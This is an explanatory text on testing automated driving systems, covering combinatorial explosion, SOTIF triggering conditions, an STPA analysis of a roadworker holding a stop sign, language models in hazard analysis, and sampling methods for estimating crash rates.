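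In other work that year, the same two researchers estimated how much testing developers could avoid by testing parts of the driving function separately. The position of the sun affects what the cameras see but not how the brakes carry out a command, so braking tests can ignore it. They split driving into layers, from perception to the execution of a manoeuvre, and counted the tests for nine scenario types. They had no failure data for automated cars, so they chose the factors and steps themselves and drew on other industries to judge how many factors must coincide to cause a failure.

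Splitting the function cut the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any three factors from 6.8 million to about 50,000, or roughly 130-fold. For any ten factors, the number fell roughly 20-fold, from 6.7 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^13, which is still far too many to run. No one had shown that separate tests can replace tests of the whole car. The Tempe crash arose from perception and braking together, so separate tests of the two could have missed the problem.

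Both estimates are out of date, because computers have improved so much since 2019 that a tenfold gap in simulation capacity may well have closed. But faster computers don't supply the representative scenario catalogues and adequate sensor simulation models that Amersbach and Winner also said were lacking. In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues still considered sensor, environment and vehicle models too inaccurate for fully virtual testing. They also noted that converting distance into a number of scenarios doesn't tell developers which scenarios to run, and they found no specific threshold in the literature for how much coverage is enough. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes a tool that its developers tried on seven scenarios with few road users, and still lists the computation that simulation requires as one of the main limits on larger scenarios.

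### Can assessors ignore most combinations?

One objection to these calculations is that most of the combinations don't matter. Some are impossible, such as low sun shining on a car deep inside a tunnel. Many others differ only in ways that don't affect the car, and in many more the car would respond in the same way.

The objection is largely right about the impossible cases. If 999 out of every 1,000 combinations of the twenty factors were impossible, 10,000 computers could test the rest in about 110 days. That is practical, though five more factors would push the time back up to nearly a thousand years. The assessors would also have to judge correctly which combinations are impossible. For example, a pedestrian on a motorway is illegal but still possible.

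Irrelevance is harder to judge, because a factor that is harmless alone can matter in combination with others. Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations produce unexpected and dangerous results even when developers have dealt with every factor individually. Developers often respond with combinatorial testing, which covers the interactions among small groups of factors and which *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls a cornerstone technique for managing the explosion of test cases. Some faults also matter much more than others. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) criticises scenario-based testing for often overlooking this difference, and observes that driving ordinary miles finds more of the common faults. A plain count of combinations also overlooks the difference, because it gives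 a rare event as much weight as a daily one.

Assessors can put the remaining cases, which the car supposedly handles alike, in one group and test a single representative, provided they know why the cases behave alike. The safe-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives a good reason because the required gap grows with the speed of the car behind. A gap that is large enough at 130 km/h is therefore also large enough at 110 km/h if everything else stays the same, so engineers need to check only the worst value. For hand-written rules, they can also look in the code for the thresholds at which the behaviour changes.

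Grouping without such a reason is a guess. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, note that a speed that represents its group well on a straight road may not do so in a sharp turn. They tested the effect on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. Experts divided the range of each continuous parameter into three parts and picked a value to represent each. The researchers then created 50 faulty versions of the cruise control and counted how many each set of tests exposed.

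With 80 tests, values drawn at random from each part exposed more faulty versions than the experts' fixed values did, which would not have happened if all the values within a part were equivalent. The experiment shows that expert judgement alone is a weak basis for grouping values. It covers only one fairly simple function in one simulator, so it can't show how often grouping fails in a complete ADS.

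A learned component weakens the basis further, because engineers cannot look up the thresholds at which a neural network changes its answer. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report the view that a perception system can be fully specified only by defining its training set, and that testing it is therefore incomplete in general. A network may recognise a pedestrian at 40 metres and at 50 metres but miss her at 45 because her coat blends into the wall behind her. Neighbouring cases usually get similar answers, but safety depends on the exceptions, and testing two neighbouring cases cannot rule out an exception between them.

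Betschinske and colleagues raise the same problem for driving scenarios in general. Testing a finite number of scenarios supports conclusions about the untested values between them only if the results change smoothly from one value to the next. Earlier research showed that this does not always hold, and a survey they cite found no method for ensuring it. Grouping is therefore easier to defend for software that plans the car's path from known positions and speeds than for software that determines those positions.

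### What a narrower domain costs

Developers can also reduce the number of combinations by narrowing the ODD. If they allow only motorways, daylight, dry roads, good visibility and stretches without construction work, five of the twenty factors are fixed at a single value. The remaining fifteen give 5^15, or about 3.1 × 10^10, combinations. 10,000 computers could test these in 35 days instead of 300 years. Eichenseer and colleagues recommend excluding unsafe conditions from the start for this reason, and Koopman and Fratrik consider it good news that vehicles with limited ODDs can skip many of the entries on their list.

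Excluding rain has a commercial drawback, because a taxi that stops running whenever it rains is not much use to its passengers. It also creates a safety problem. A car confined to dry roads has to notice when rain begins and then get its passengers somewhere safe on a wet road, which its developers hoped to avoid testing. Each exclusion adds a boundary, and the car will cross some of those boundaries often. In a city with frequent showers, a system designed for light rain may be easier to defend than one that has to stop several times a week. Excluding tunnels causes far fewer problems because their locations are known in advance.

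Narrowing the ODD also works only for conditions that somebody thought to name. An ODD limited to dry motorways in daylight does not exclude mud from a tractor, a mattress that has fallen off a lorry or a low sun behind a road sign. The car is inside its ODD in all three cases, but its developers may not have prepared it for any of them. "Daylight" is also imprecise, because it does not specify when dusk begins. Koopman and Fratrik noticed the problem in the US road safety regulator's short list of ODD factors. The list covers road types, geography, speed and weather, then ends with "other domain constraints". In their experience, this last category can be extensive and is difficult to fill in for anyone who has not worked on such vehicles.

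## Finding the requirements that are missing

To fill in that last category, developers have to search for situations that their requirements do not cover. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 sets out how to organise the search. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is insufficient (ISO, 2022).

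### Triggering conditions and the four areas

In ISO's terms, a car has a functional insufficiency when its specification leaves something out or its technology cannot do what a situation requires. The insufficiency may stay harmless for years, until a triggering condition in some scenario causes hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the misidentification. Misuse can also be a triggering condition, for instance when a driver switches on a system designed for motorways in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign.

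ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car copes, and the developers can show it | The developers must change the car or keep it out of the situation |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

The aim is to make the area of unknown and hazardous scenarios as small as possible. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) points out that "known" has no objective definition, because each manufacturer or test organisation may have its own database of scenarios. Uber's operators in Tempe knew that people crossed mid-block, but the software's goals left this out. Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the car, so a team cannot copy the classification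 from another company's car.

Developers work through the standard in a loop. They specify the function and its ODD, identify hazards and decide how much risk may remain. Then they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the car's response to each one is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system, restrict the function, hand control to a person or take measures against misuse. They update the specification and test the car, first in known scenarios and then in ways that may reveal new ones, such as long road trials. Any new scenario they find moves from unknown to known, and a successful repair makes a hazardous scenario harmless. A repair can also introduce new insufficiencies, so the developers have to repeat the process.

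The standard gives little help with the search. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that it lists scenario factors as a starting point but gives no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer also note that it does not specify how to generate scenarios or how to measure whether a set of them is good enough.

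### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The analysis methods in ISO 21448 include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of safety researcher Nancy Leveson's model of accidents. According to the summary of that model in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed.

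Older methods focus on failures. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to the component failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component could fail and what would follow. Neither method would have led naturally to the Tempe crash, in which no sensor or system failed. An analyst could have added "software misclassifies pedestrian" to a fault tree, but only after thinking of it independently.

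STPA has four steps, and the Tempe crash can illustrate them, with the benefit of hindsight.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car that keeps its speed towards a person.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Uber's diagram would include the software, the brakes and the human operator.
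3. They go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities: the command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or stopped early. The one-second delay before emergency braking would come up under "mistimed".
4. For each unsafe control action they look for causal scenarios, which explain how it could come about. The software may have the wrong picture of the situation, or may leave time for an operator who is looking at her phone.

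The analysts then turn each unsafe action and its causes into requirements. For example, the software must not delay braking on the assumption that the operator will act.

The checklist makes the search systematic but laborious. For a system with five controllers, four commands per controller and six questions per command, analysts must answer 120 questions before they look for causes. STPA also covers only what the analysts put in the diagram. If they leave out a person who can direct the car, the checklist will include no questions about that person's commands. Adee and colleagues also observe that STPA does not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

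### Two people with a hand on a stop sign

Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes two scenes that look almost alike but differ in whether a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground. In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and drive on. In the second, a roadworker holds a pole with a stop sign on it. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any respectable set of training images contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, so nothing in either scene is new.

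Koopman uses the pair as an illustration and doesn't analyse it with ISO 21448 or STPA, but it is a good exercise for both. Suppose roadworks have closed one lane of a two-way road, and a worker at each end lets traffic through in turn.

Following ISO 21448, the developers start from the function, which is to stop at the sign, give way, and go when the road is clear. The hazard is that the car enters the single open lane while traffic is coming the other way. The specification is insufficient because it covers only one kind of stop sign, and the triggering condition is a sign held by a worker. So the developers add a rule for hand-held signs.

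The new rule works only if the car can recognise such a sign, which leads to more triggering conditions. A traffic cone may hide the foot of the pole, the roadworks may be round a corner, or the map may still show a permanent sign that the council has removed from that spot. High-visibility clothing helps identify the worker, but it could also make the car fail to detect her. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

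With STPA, the developers list two losses, injury and a blocked road. The hazards are that the car enters an occupied lane and that it stays stopped in traffic for no reason. The two scenes differ in the control structure because the worker, who gives the car commands through the sign, is a controller and the pedestrian is not. A remote assistant, who helps the car from an office when its software has low confidence, is also a controller. The developers can then examine the command to move off.

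| The command to move off | Worker holding the sign | Pedestrian touching a fixed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Never comes | The worker shows "slow" and the car stays put | The pedestrian is waiting for a friend and the car waits too |
| Comes when it should not | The worker is still showing "stop" | The pedestrian has begun to cross |
| Comes at the wrong moment | The worker is still turning the sign, or has just turned it back | The pedestrian has let go but not yet chosen a direction |
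| Ends too early | The car halts halfway along the single lane | The car halts in the middle of the junction |

The first analysis found some causes of these actions, such as a hidden pole. Other causes involve people. The remote assistant may see only a live picture of someone standing at a stop sign and tell the car to go. Koopman warns that assistants may need to review what happened before the call for help, and that the car can't be expected to catch their mistakes. The worker may also see the car standing still, wrongly assume that it is waiting for her signal, and step into the lane. With a human driver, she could have made eye contact first.

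Together, the two analyses produce requirements like these:

1. The ADS must classify each stop sign as fixed, hand-held or uncertain, and must not rely on clothing or the map alone.
2. While a hand-held sign shows "stop", the car must stay stopped even if the road looks clear.
3. The car may move off only when the sign has shown "slow" for a set time and no traffic is approaching in the open lane.
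4. At a fixed sign, the car must treat a person touching the pole as someone who may cross, and may go once the person has crossed or has shown no intention of crossing for a set time.
5. If the type of sign is uncertain, the car must treat it as hand-held and call a remote assistant after a set time.
6. The assistant must see a recording of the approach and identify the type of sign before letting the car go.
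7. The car must show people outside whether it is waiting or about to move.

The third, sixth and seventh come mainly from STPA. A thorough team could have found the sixth without STPA, since ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance, but the diagram makes the remote assistant hard to overlook.

The fifth requirement replaces one hazard with another. Teenagers leaning on an ordinary stop sign could hold up the car, and the traffic behind it, until an assistant answers. The developers have to get the waiting times from observation and tests, because neither method supplies them. The list still doesn't cover a worker who waves a car through with her free hand while the sign shows "stop", or Koopman's student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

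### Where the candidates come from

Neither method can deal with a hand-held stop sign until somebody has thought of it. Expert lists, such as Koopman and Fratrik's 50 entries, are the easiest source to use and can include situations that no test car has encountered, but their contents depend on who wrote them. Siddique (2026) says in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, which is a good reason to consult several engineers.

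Accident records contain combinations that have caused harm. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a language model that turns US crash reports, including their sketches, into simulator scenarios. It reproduced the vehicles' behaviour and paths with over 97% accuracy against a human-prepared reference. When the researchers ran 2,000 random variations of each scenario, the traffic violations in the original reports, such as running a red light, consistently recurred. But most crash reports describe human drivers' mistakes. People rarely confuse a roadworker with a pedestrian, so the records may contain few crashes with that cause, even if driverless cars would often make that mistake.

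Recorded driving shows how the car's own sensors behave. Adee and colleagues used about 20,000 labelled instances recorded by a car with four lidars, mostly on European motorways. Two experts first named conditions they expected to make the software miss objects, such as one object partly hiding another. The researchers built these conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination, and learned the probabilities from part of the data.

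They then looked in the rest of the data for results that were improbable according to the network. Each result has a p-value, which is roughly the share of training results that were at least as improbable. About one result in twenty should fall below a 5% threshold by chance, so a scene with twenty objects is surprising enough to examine if more than one object falls below it. The experts searched such scenes for causes missing from the network. One scene showed cars loaded on a trailer and contained labeling errors. If adding a new cause to the network reduces the number of surprising scenes, the experts can accept it as a triggering condition.

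This is a good way to catch what the experts forgot, because the data can contradict them. Experts still have to recognise the cause, and the method works only for conditions in the recordings, so it can't help with hand-held stop signs, for example, if the car has never driven past one.

### Automatic generation and its gaps

Researchers have tried to generate scenarios automatically from such sources. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer reviewed this work up to the end of 2022, keeping 159 of 892 articles after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. Most approaches derived scenarios from recorded data. Others searched for the most dangerous values, combined building blocks systematically, relied on experts or, in a few cases, drew values at random.

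The reviewers found no automated approach that was complete. They showed this by naming things that an approach left out, such as gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings or a broken bulb in a traffic light. They drew these examples from their own knowledge, so experts could add them, but they can't write scenarios by hand on the scale needed. The approaches concentrated on moving road users. On average, they covered temporary changes to the road least, and these include construction sites and therefore the worker with the sign.

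The review sets a demanding standard but says that a limited ODD can be covered. It recommends combining techniques, because recorded data gives realistic scenarios, systematic combination gives variety, and a search for dangerous values finds the car's weaknesses.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes scenes built in the Unity game engine and saved as files so that an assessor can rerun them. Each file links a triggering condition, such as clutter or a narrow passage, to the weakness it exposed. These files help with documentation, but they don't show that the set of triggering conditions is complete. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a process in which developers derive test cases from triggering conditions they have already identified, so the tests don't cover any condition the developers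 overlooked.

### Language models in hazard analysis

A language model can suggest hazards in minutes, and its training text covers far more roadworks than any engineer has read about. Evidence on the quality of these suggestions is mixed. *A Case Study of STPA using ChatGPT* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to automatic emergency braking and to an electricity system. It concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, but may outperform human experts with careful design. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and a related method without human help. Both models produced plenty of material but failed to follow up on their earlier answers or to reason about the system as a whole, which is the purpose of STPA.

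The largest comparison with experts is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases of unintended acceleration from hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for industrial car projects. They gave nine language models the driving situation and three worked examples, and asked for the hazardous event, the people at risk and the ISO 26262 ratings. Another language model scored the written answers against the experts' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

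The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They were much worse at describing how the hazardous event arises in the particular situation, with a best score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the expert described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description mentioned a straight road but left out the slope and the distance, which are the kind of details that make up triggering conditions.

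The models also did poorly at assigning risk levels. Their best score, averaged over the levels, was 0.261 out of 1, compared with 0.171 for a simple set of hand-written rules. With the worked examples alone, the models wrongly assigned 14.9% of the hazards in levels A to C to ordinary quality management. That figure rose to 41.0% when the researchers also asked them to write out their reasoning first.

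These results come from one kind of malfunction under ISO 26262, so they provide little direct evidence about triggering conditions. More capable models have also appeared since the tests. The tests used the experts' analyses as the answer key, so a model would have received no credit for identifying a real hazard the experts had missed, even though developers most want a model to find such hazards in this search.

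Tetteh and colleagues left less to the model by writing a program that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the program listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Every command in the diagram gets examined, but the model also draws the diagram, so it can still leave out the roadworker.

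In earlier studies that Siddique collects, Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses, and Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. Siddique is more worried about the effect on the engineers. People who start from a model's draft tend to check what is in it instead of looking for what is missing, and they may doubt a hazard that they alone have noticed. His estimate that they spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking is a guess, but research on other kinds of automation supports the general tendency. He advises engineers to finish their own analysis before they see the model's, or to ask the model only for gaps in theirs. Both precautions are easy to take and keep the model's main advantage, its breadth.

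### Where the work goes wrong in practice

Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022), in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 specialists, ten from industry and three from research institutes. Many asked which scenarios to test and where to get them. One said that people use the word "scenario" for different things, and another said that the field needs a formal rule for when enough testing has been done. Several had trouble linking scenarios to test cases. Without that link, a team can discover a triggering condition and never test it.

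Eleven of the 13 mentioned a more surprising difficulty, that the car may avoid the situation the testers want to create. A test driver can deliberately let another car cut in closely, but an ADS may slow down early and widen the gap. In the roadworker example, a cautious car might stop so far back that it never has to read the sign. The log would then show a safe stop, although the test never reached the triggering condition. Beringhoff and colleagues found few proposed solutions.

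The sample is small, and one researcher carried out and analysed all the interviews, so the counts don't show how common each problem is across the industry. Simulation and test tools have also improved since 2022.

### How to recognise a real search

An assessor should start by following a few triggering conditions through the records of a hazard analysis, rather than judging it by its length, especially now that a language model can fill in hundreds of rows. Each condition should lead to a change in the car, a change in the ODD, or a test that shows why neither was necessary. If the whole analysis changed nothing, the team probably wrote it up after finishing the design. Dates in the records help the assessor check this, as do the candidates the team rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

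The conditions should also be specific to this car. "Spray from lorries on the lower left lidar at over 80 km/h" suggests that somebody examined its sensors, whereas "heavy rain" could come from a list for any car. The assessor can ask where each condition came from, and whether engineers did their own analysis before they saw a model's draft. If every entry comes from one workshop or one model, there is no separate analysis that could contradict the list.

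The assessor should check that the triggering condition really occurred in each test. In the stop-sign case, the worker and the sign must have been in the camera's view, and the car must have stopped close enough that it had to decide whether the sign was fixed or hand-held. Pairs of tests that differ only in this respect are especially informative, because a car that always waits for a remote assistant would pass the roadworker test without telling the signs apart.

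Assessors also need to check the training data of learned components for gaps. Rabe notes in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that ISO 21448 lacks explicit support for managing datasets, and proposes linking each scenario in the ODD to its recorded examples. An assessor could then count how many hand-held stop signs the training data contains and how many of them have the foot of the pole hidden. Even if there are enough examples, the component still needs a new test, since Koopman warns that extra training on a problem sometimes fails to fix it.

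The assessor can also test the team's search by collecting some triggering conditions from crash reports and other projects, keeping them secret from the team, and comparing them with the team's list. If the list lacks only one or two of them, that proves little, because every list has gaps. If it lacks half, the team should search again before anyone uses the list to choose tests.

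## Choosing which scenarios to test

Even with a good list of triggering conditions, developers can test only a tiny share of the situations in the ODD, and what they can claim from the results depends on how they choose those situations. Testing every combination of two or three factors can rule out faults that depend on those combinations alone, for the values tested. If a search finds a crash, developers know that the car has a fault, but not how often the fault will cause crashes in real traffic. To estimate a crash rate, they have to draw scenarios from a model of real traffic, and the estimate can't be more reliable than that model.

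### Covering pairs and triples

Combinatorial testing covers the combinations of values only within small groups of factors, so it needs few tests even for the earlier twenty factors with five values each. The factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. Each test sets all twenty factors and therefore covers 190 of these combinations, one per pair, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. For groups of three factors, there are 142,500 combinations and each test covers 1,140, so at least 125 tests are needed.

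A set of tests that covers every combination of values for any t factors is called a covering array of strength t. Real arrays are larger than these minimums because the tests overlap. The encyclopedia entry *Combinatorial Testing* reports that 45 tests are enough to cover all pairs in this case. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), build the arrays automatically.

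Suppose the car misses a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet, her coat is dark and a parked van hides her legs. An array of pairs includes every pair of these conditions but need not include a test with all four, so the car may pass every test and still have the fault. There are about three million combinations of values for four factors, and 45 tests can contain at most 7% of them. An array for triples with the minimum 125 tests could contain at most 20%.

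How much this matters depends on how many factors must combine to cause real failures. NIST found that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it examined, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. It calls this the interaction rule. Kuhn, who collected the evidence at NIST, found a maximum of four to six factors in six studies, one of which used errors that researchers had planted. If no failure needs more than six factors, an array of strength six, which has at least 15,625 tests, would find them all. Even if the array were ten times that size, one computer running a test per second would finish in under two days.

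The main obstacle is limited evidence rather than computing power. The evidence that failures depend on only a few factors comes from programs such as browsers, databases and servers, and Kuhn, in slides for NASA, calls for more empirical work even on those. A failure in hand-written code usually depends on a few conditions that a programmer wrote into it. A neural network combines thousands of pixels at once, and there is no similar reason to expect its failures to need only a few factors. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with testing learned systems, describes the rule as an assumption of the method.

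The guarantee also depends on how testers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. In driving, testers could treat rain and light as two factors with five values each, or merge them into one "weather" factor with 25 values. If road surface is another factor with five values, covering all pairs with the merged factor takes at least 125 tests, because every kind of weather must be tested on every surface. Separate factors need far fewer tests, but those tests could leave out heavy rain at dusk on cobbles and still reach 100% pairwise coverage.

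Finally, an array covers only the chosen values, and the cruise-control experiment by Birkemeyer and colleagues showed that a fixed value can represent its range badly. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes a sensible remedy, which is to use the array to choose a range for each factor and then draw an exact value from each range at random. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds boundary tests to arrays of strength two or three.

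### Replaying recorded drives

Developers can also replay recorded drives in a simulator. The recordings are realistic, but Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) argue in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* that a drive which exposed a fault in one version may be useless for testing the next. Their example is a lane-change assistant that pulls in too close behind a car in the adjacent lane. The developers fix it by making it change lanes only when the gap is large. When they replay the drive, the new version stays in its lane. It passes the test, but there is no longer a lane change in which to measure the gap. The new version may still pull in too close in other situations, and the developers need a different drive to find out.

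The replay does check that the car doesn't change lanes in this situation. However, Pretschner and colleagues argue that countless other recordings would also produce no lane change, and that nothing makes this one a better test. They conclude that replaying recordings on a changed system is no better than random testing. That seems a little harsh, since rerunning an old failure takes little effort and would show if an update had brought the fault back. But developers shouldn't count the rerun as new evidence that lane changes are safe.

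In a plain replay, the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the ADS does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the car behind may run into it, even though a human driver would have slowed down.

### Searching for failures

Pretschner and colleagues recommend searching for new tests for each version. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, call this kind of search falsification because it aims to find one counterexample to a safety property. After each simulated run, a program calculates a score that is positive if the property held and negative if it failed. For the lane change, the score could be the smallest gap to the car ahead minus the required gap. The program uses the scores to choose the speeds and starting positions for the next run. A negative score means the program has found a fault, and a score just above zero marks a near miss worth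 examining.

A search that finds no failures does little to prove that the system is safe. Pretschner and colleagues acknowledge that such searches can't guarantee finding the worst case, and that experts choose the scenario types with no obvious way to tell whether the catalogue is complete. For example, a search through lane-change scenarios won't test how the system responds to a roadworker with a stop sign.

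Crashes found in testing may not matter. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to cause as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight cars nearest to an automated one. In one case, three cars worked together to box in the automated car. Real drivers hardly ever cooperate like this, and a boxed-in car may have no way out, so somebody has to judge whether such a crash calls for a repair.

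Most tests place one automated car in traffic that the tester has set up. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) test several automated cars together, searching for safety-critical scenarios that are as simple as possible. They report finding some that existing approaches miss. Testing these interactions matters more as driverless taxis meet each other more often.

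### Sampling from traffic, and importance sampling

Testers can estimate how often the car will crash by building a model of ordinary traffic from recorded driving, drawing scenarios from it at random, and counting the crashes. This is fair but slow, because the precision depends on the number of crashes. Testers need about 30 crashes to estimate the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. If the car crashes once in six million tests, that takes about 190 million tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that rare road layouts are also slow to turn up.

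Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so:

P(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ P(A|xᵢ) W(xᵢ), with W(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here P(A) is the crash rate, n is the number of tests, and xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic does in test i. P(A|xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The weight W is the probability of that traffic in the ordinary model, P, divided by its probability in the tests, q.

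Suppose another driver cuts in hard once in 10,000 drives, the car being tested crashes in 2% of those cases, and it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is 2 crashes per million drives, so getting 30 crashes by ordinary sampling would take about 15 million tests. If the hard cut-in instead happens in half the tests, getting 30 crashes takes only about 3,000. Each test with a hard cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 tests there are about 500 hard cut-ins and 10 crashes, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 2 per million.

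This method reduces the number of tests needed only if the testers guess correctly where the danger lies. Suppose one of the 500 ordinary drives also ends in a crash. Ordinary drives make up nearly all real traffic but only half the tests, so each has a weight of about 2. That single crash would raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 2 per thousand. The errors would average out over many repetitions, but the estimate from any one set of tests could be very wrong. If the testers had left out ordinary drives, they would have missed this danger and the estimate would have stayed at 2 per million. The formula is therefore unbiased only if q is above zero for every scenario that can occur in ordinary traffic and lead to a crash.

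### The curse of rarity

Choosing q by hand is feasible for one cut-in, but not for long drives among many cars. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to two compounding problems: driving involves a huge number of variables, and dangerous events are so rare that most data contain hardly any information about them. The second problem gets harder as cars get better, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

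Importance sampling becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every step. If the test traffic differs from ordinary traffic by a factor of only 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight can change by a factor of nearly 14,000. A few drives can then dominate the estimate, which increases its variance. In a longer preprint with the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) say this is why most earlier uses of importance sampling covered only simple scenarios.

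Training a neural network to find a good q instead is difficult because informative samples are rare. Training adjusts the network using the average of many samples, and uneventful driving adds noise to that average without adding information. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if one sample in a million is informative, using all the data makes the variance at least a million times larger than it would be with the informative samples alone.

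### The 2023 experiment with trained traffic

Feng and colleagues tackled both problems in an experiment published in *Nature*. Their simulated cars almost always behave like the human drivers in recorded data. At each moment, a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest danger makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sudden lane change. Every other car keeps driving normally. The weight therefore changes at only a few moments, which limits the growth in variance.

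To train the network, the researchers removed the time steps when no crash was near and joined the remaining ones. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. They rewarded the network for making the crash estimate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible.

The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
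|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove on empty tracks among virtual cars. For comparison, the researchers ran about 234 million tests in ordinary traffic in the first simulation, but they didn't drive millions of such tests on the track. In the simulation, the automated car crashed about once in 300 tests with the trained traffic and once in six million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests, and so did the types and severity of crashes.

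The same trained traffic gave an accurate estimate for a second automated car, about a thousand times faster than ordinary sampling. This partly answers the objection to replay, because the traffic reacts to the car being tested. But a very different car might crash in situations that the trained traffic seldom creates, and a few heavily weighted crashes would then make the estimate unreliable again.

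The experiment varied the road layout and the movement of vehicles, which are two of the six layers that researchers commonly use to describe a scenario. It left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, and only one car at a time could turn hostile. The estimate is "unbiased" only in the sense that it agrees on average with the researchers' own model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers behave differently, testing with the trained traffic is still faster than ordinary sampling but produces the same wrong answer.

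### Measuring coverage

Testers also need to know which parts of the ODD their scenarios have reached. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed four coverage measures and tried them on drone videos of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios of ten types, including 2,992 cut-ins.

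Their first measure takes a list of tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane to the left", and checks whether every scenario type occurs with every tag at least n times:

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

N is the number of scenarios with a given type and tag, and the sum runs over all 180 combinations of the ten types and 18 tags. The rarest combination had 12 scenarios, so coverage was 100% for n = 10 and fell once n rose above 12.

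The other three measures show whether the scenario types account for what is in the recordings. One is the share of time when at least one scenario is under way. Another is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario, and the last also takes into account how long they do so. The ten types covered about 75% of the time. In the remaining 25%, there was often no other vehicle, and any that were present did nothing on the list. Adding the type "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100%.

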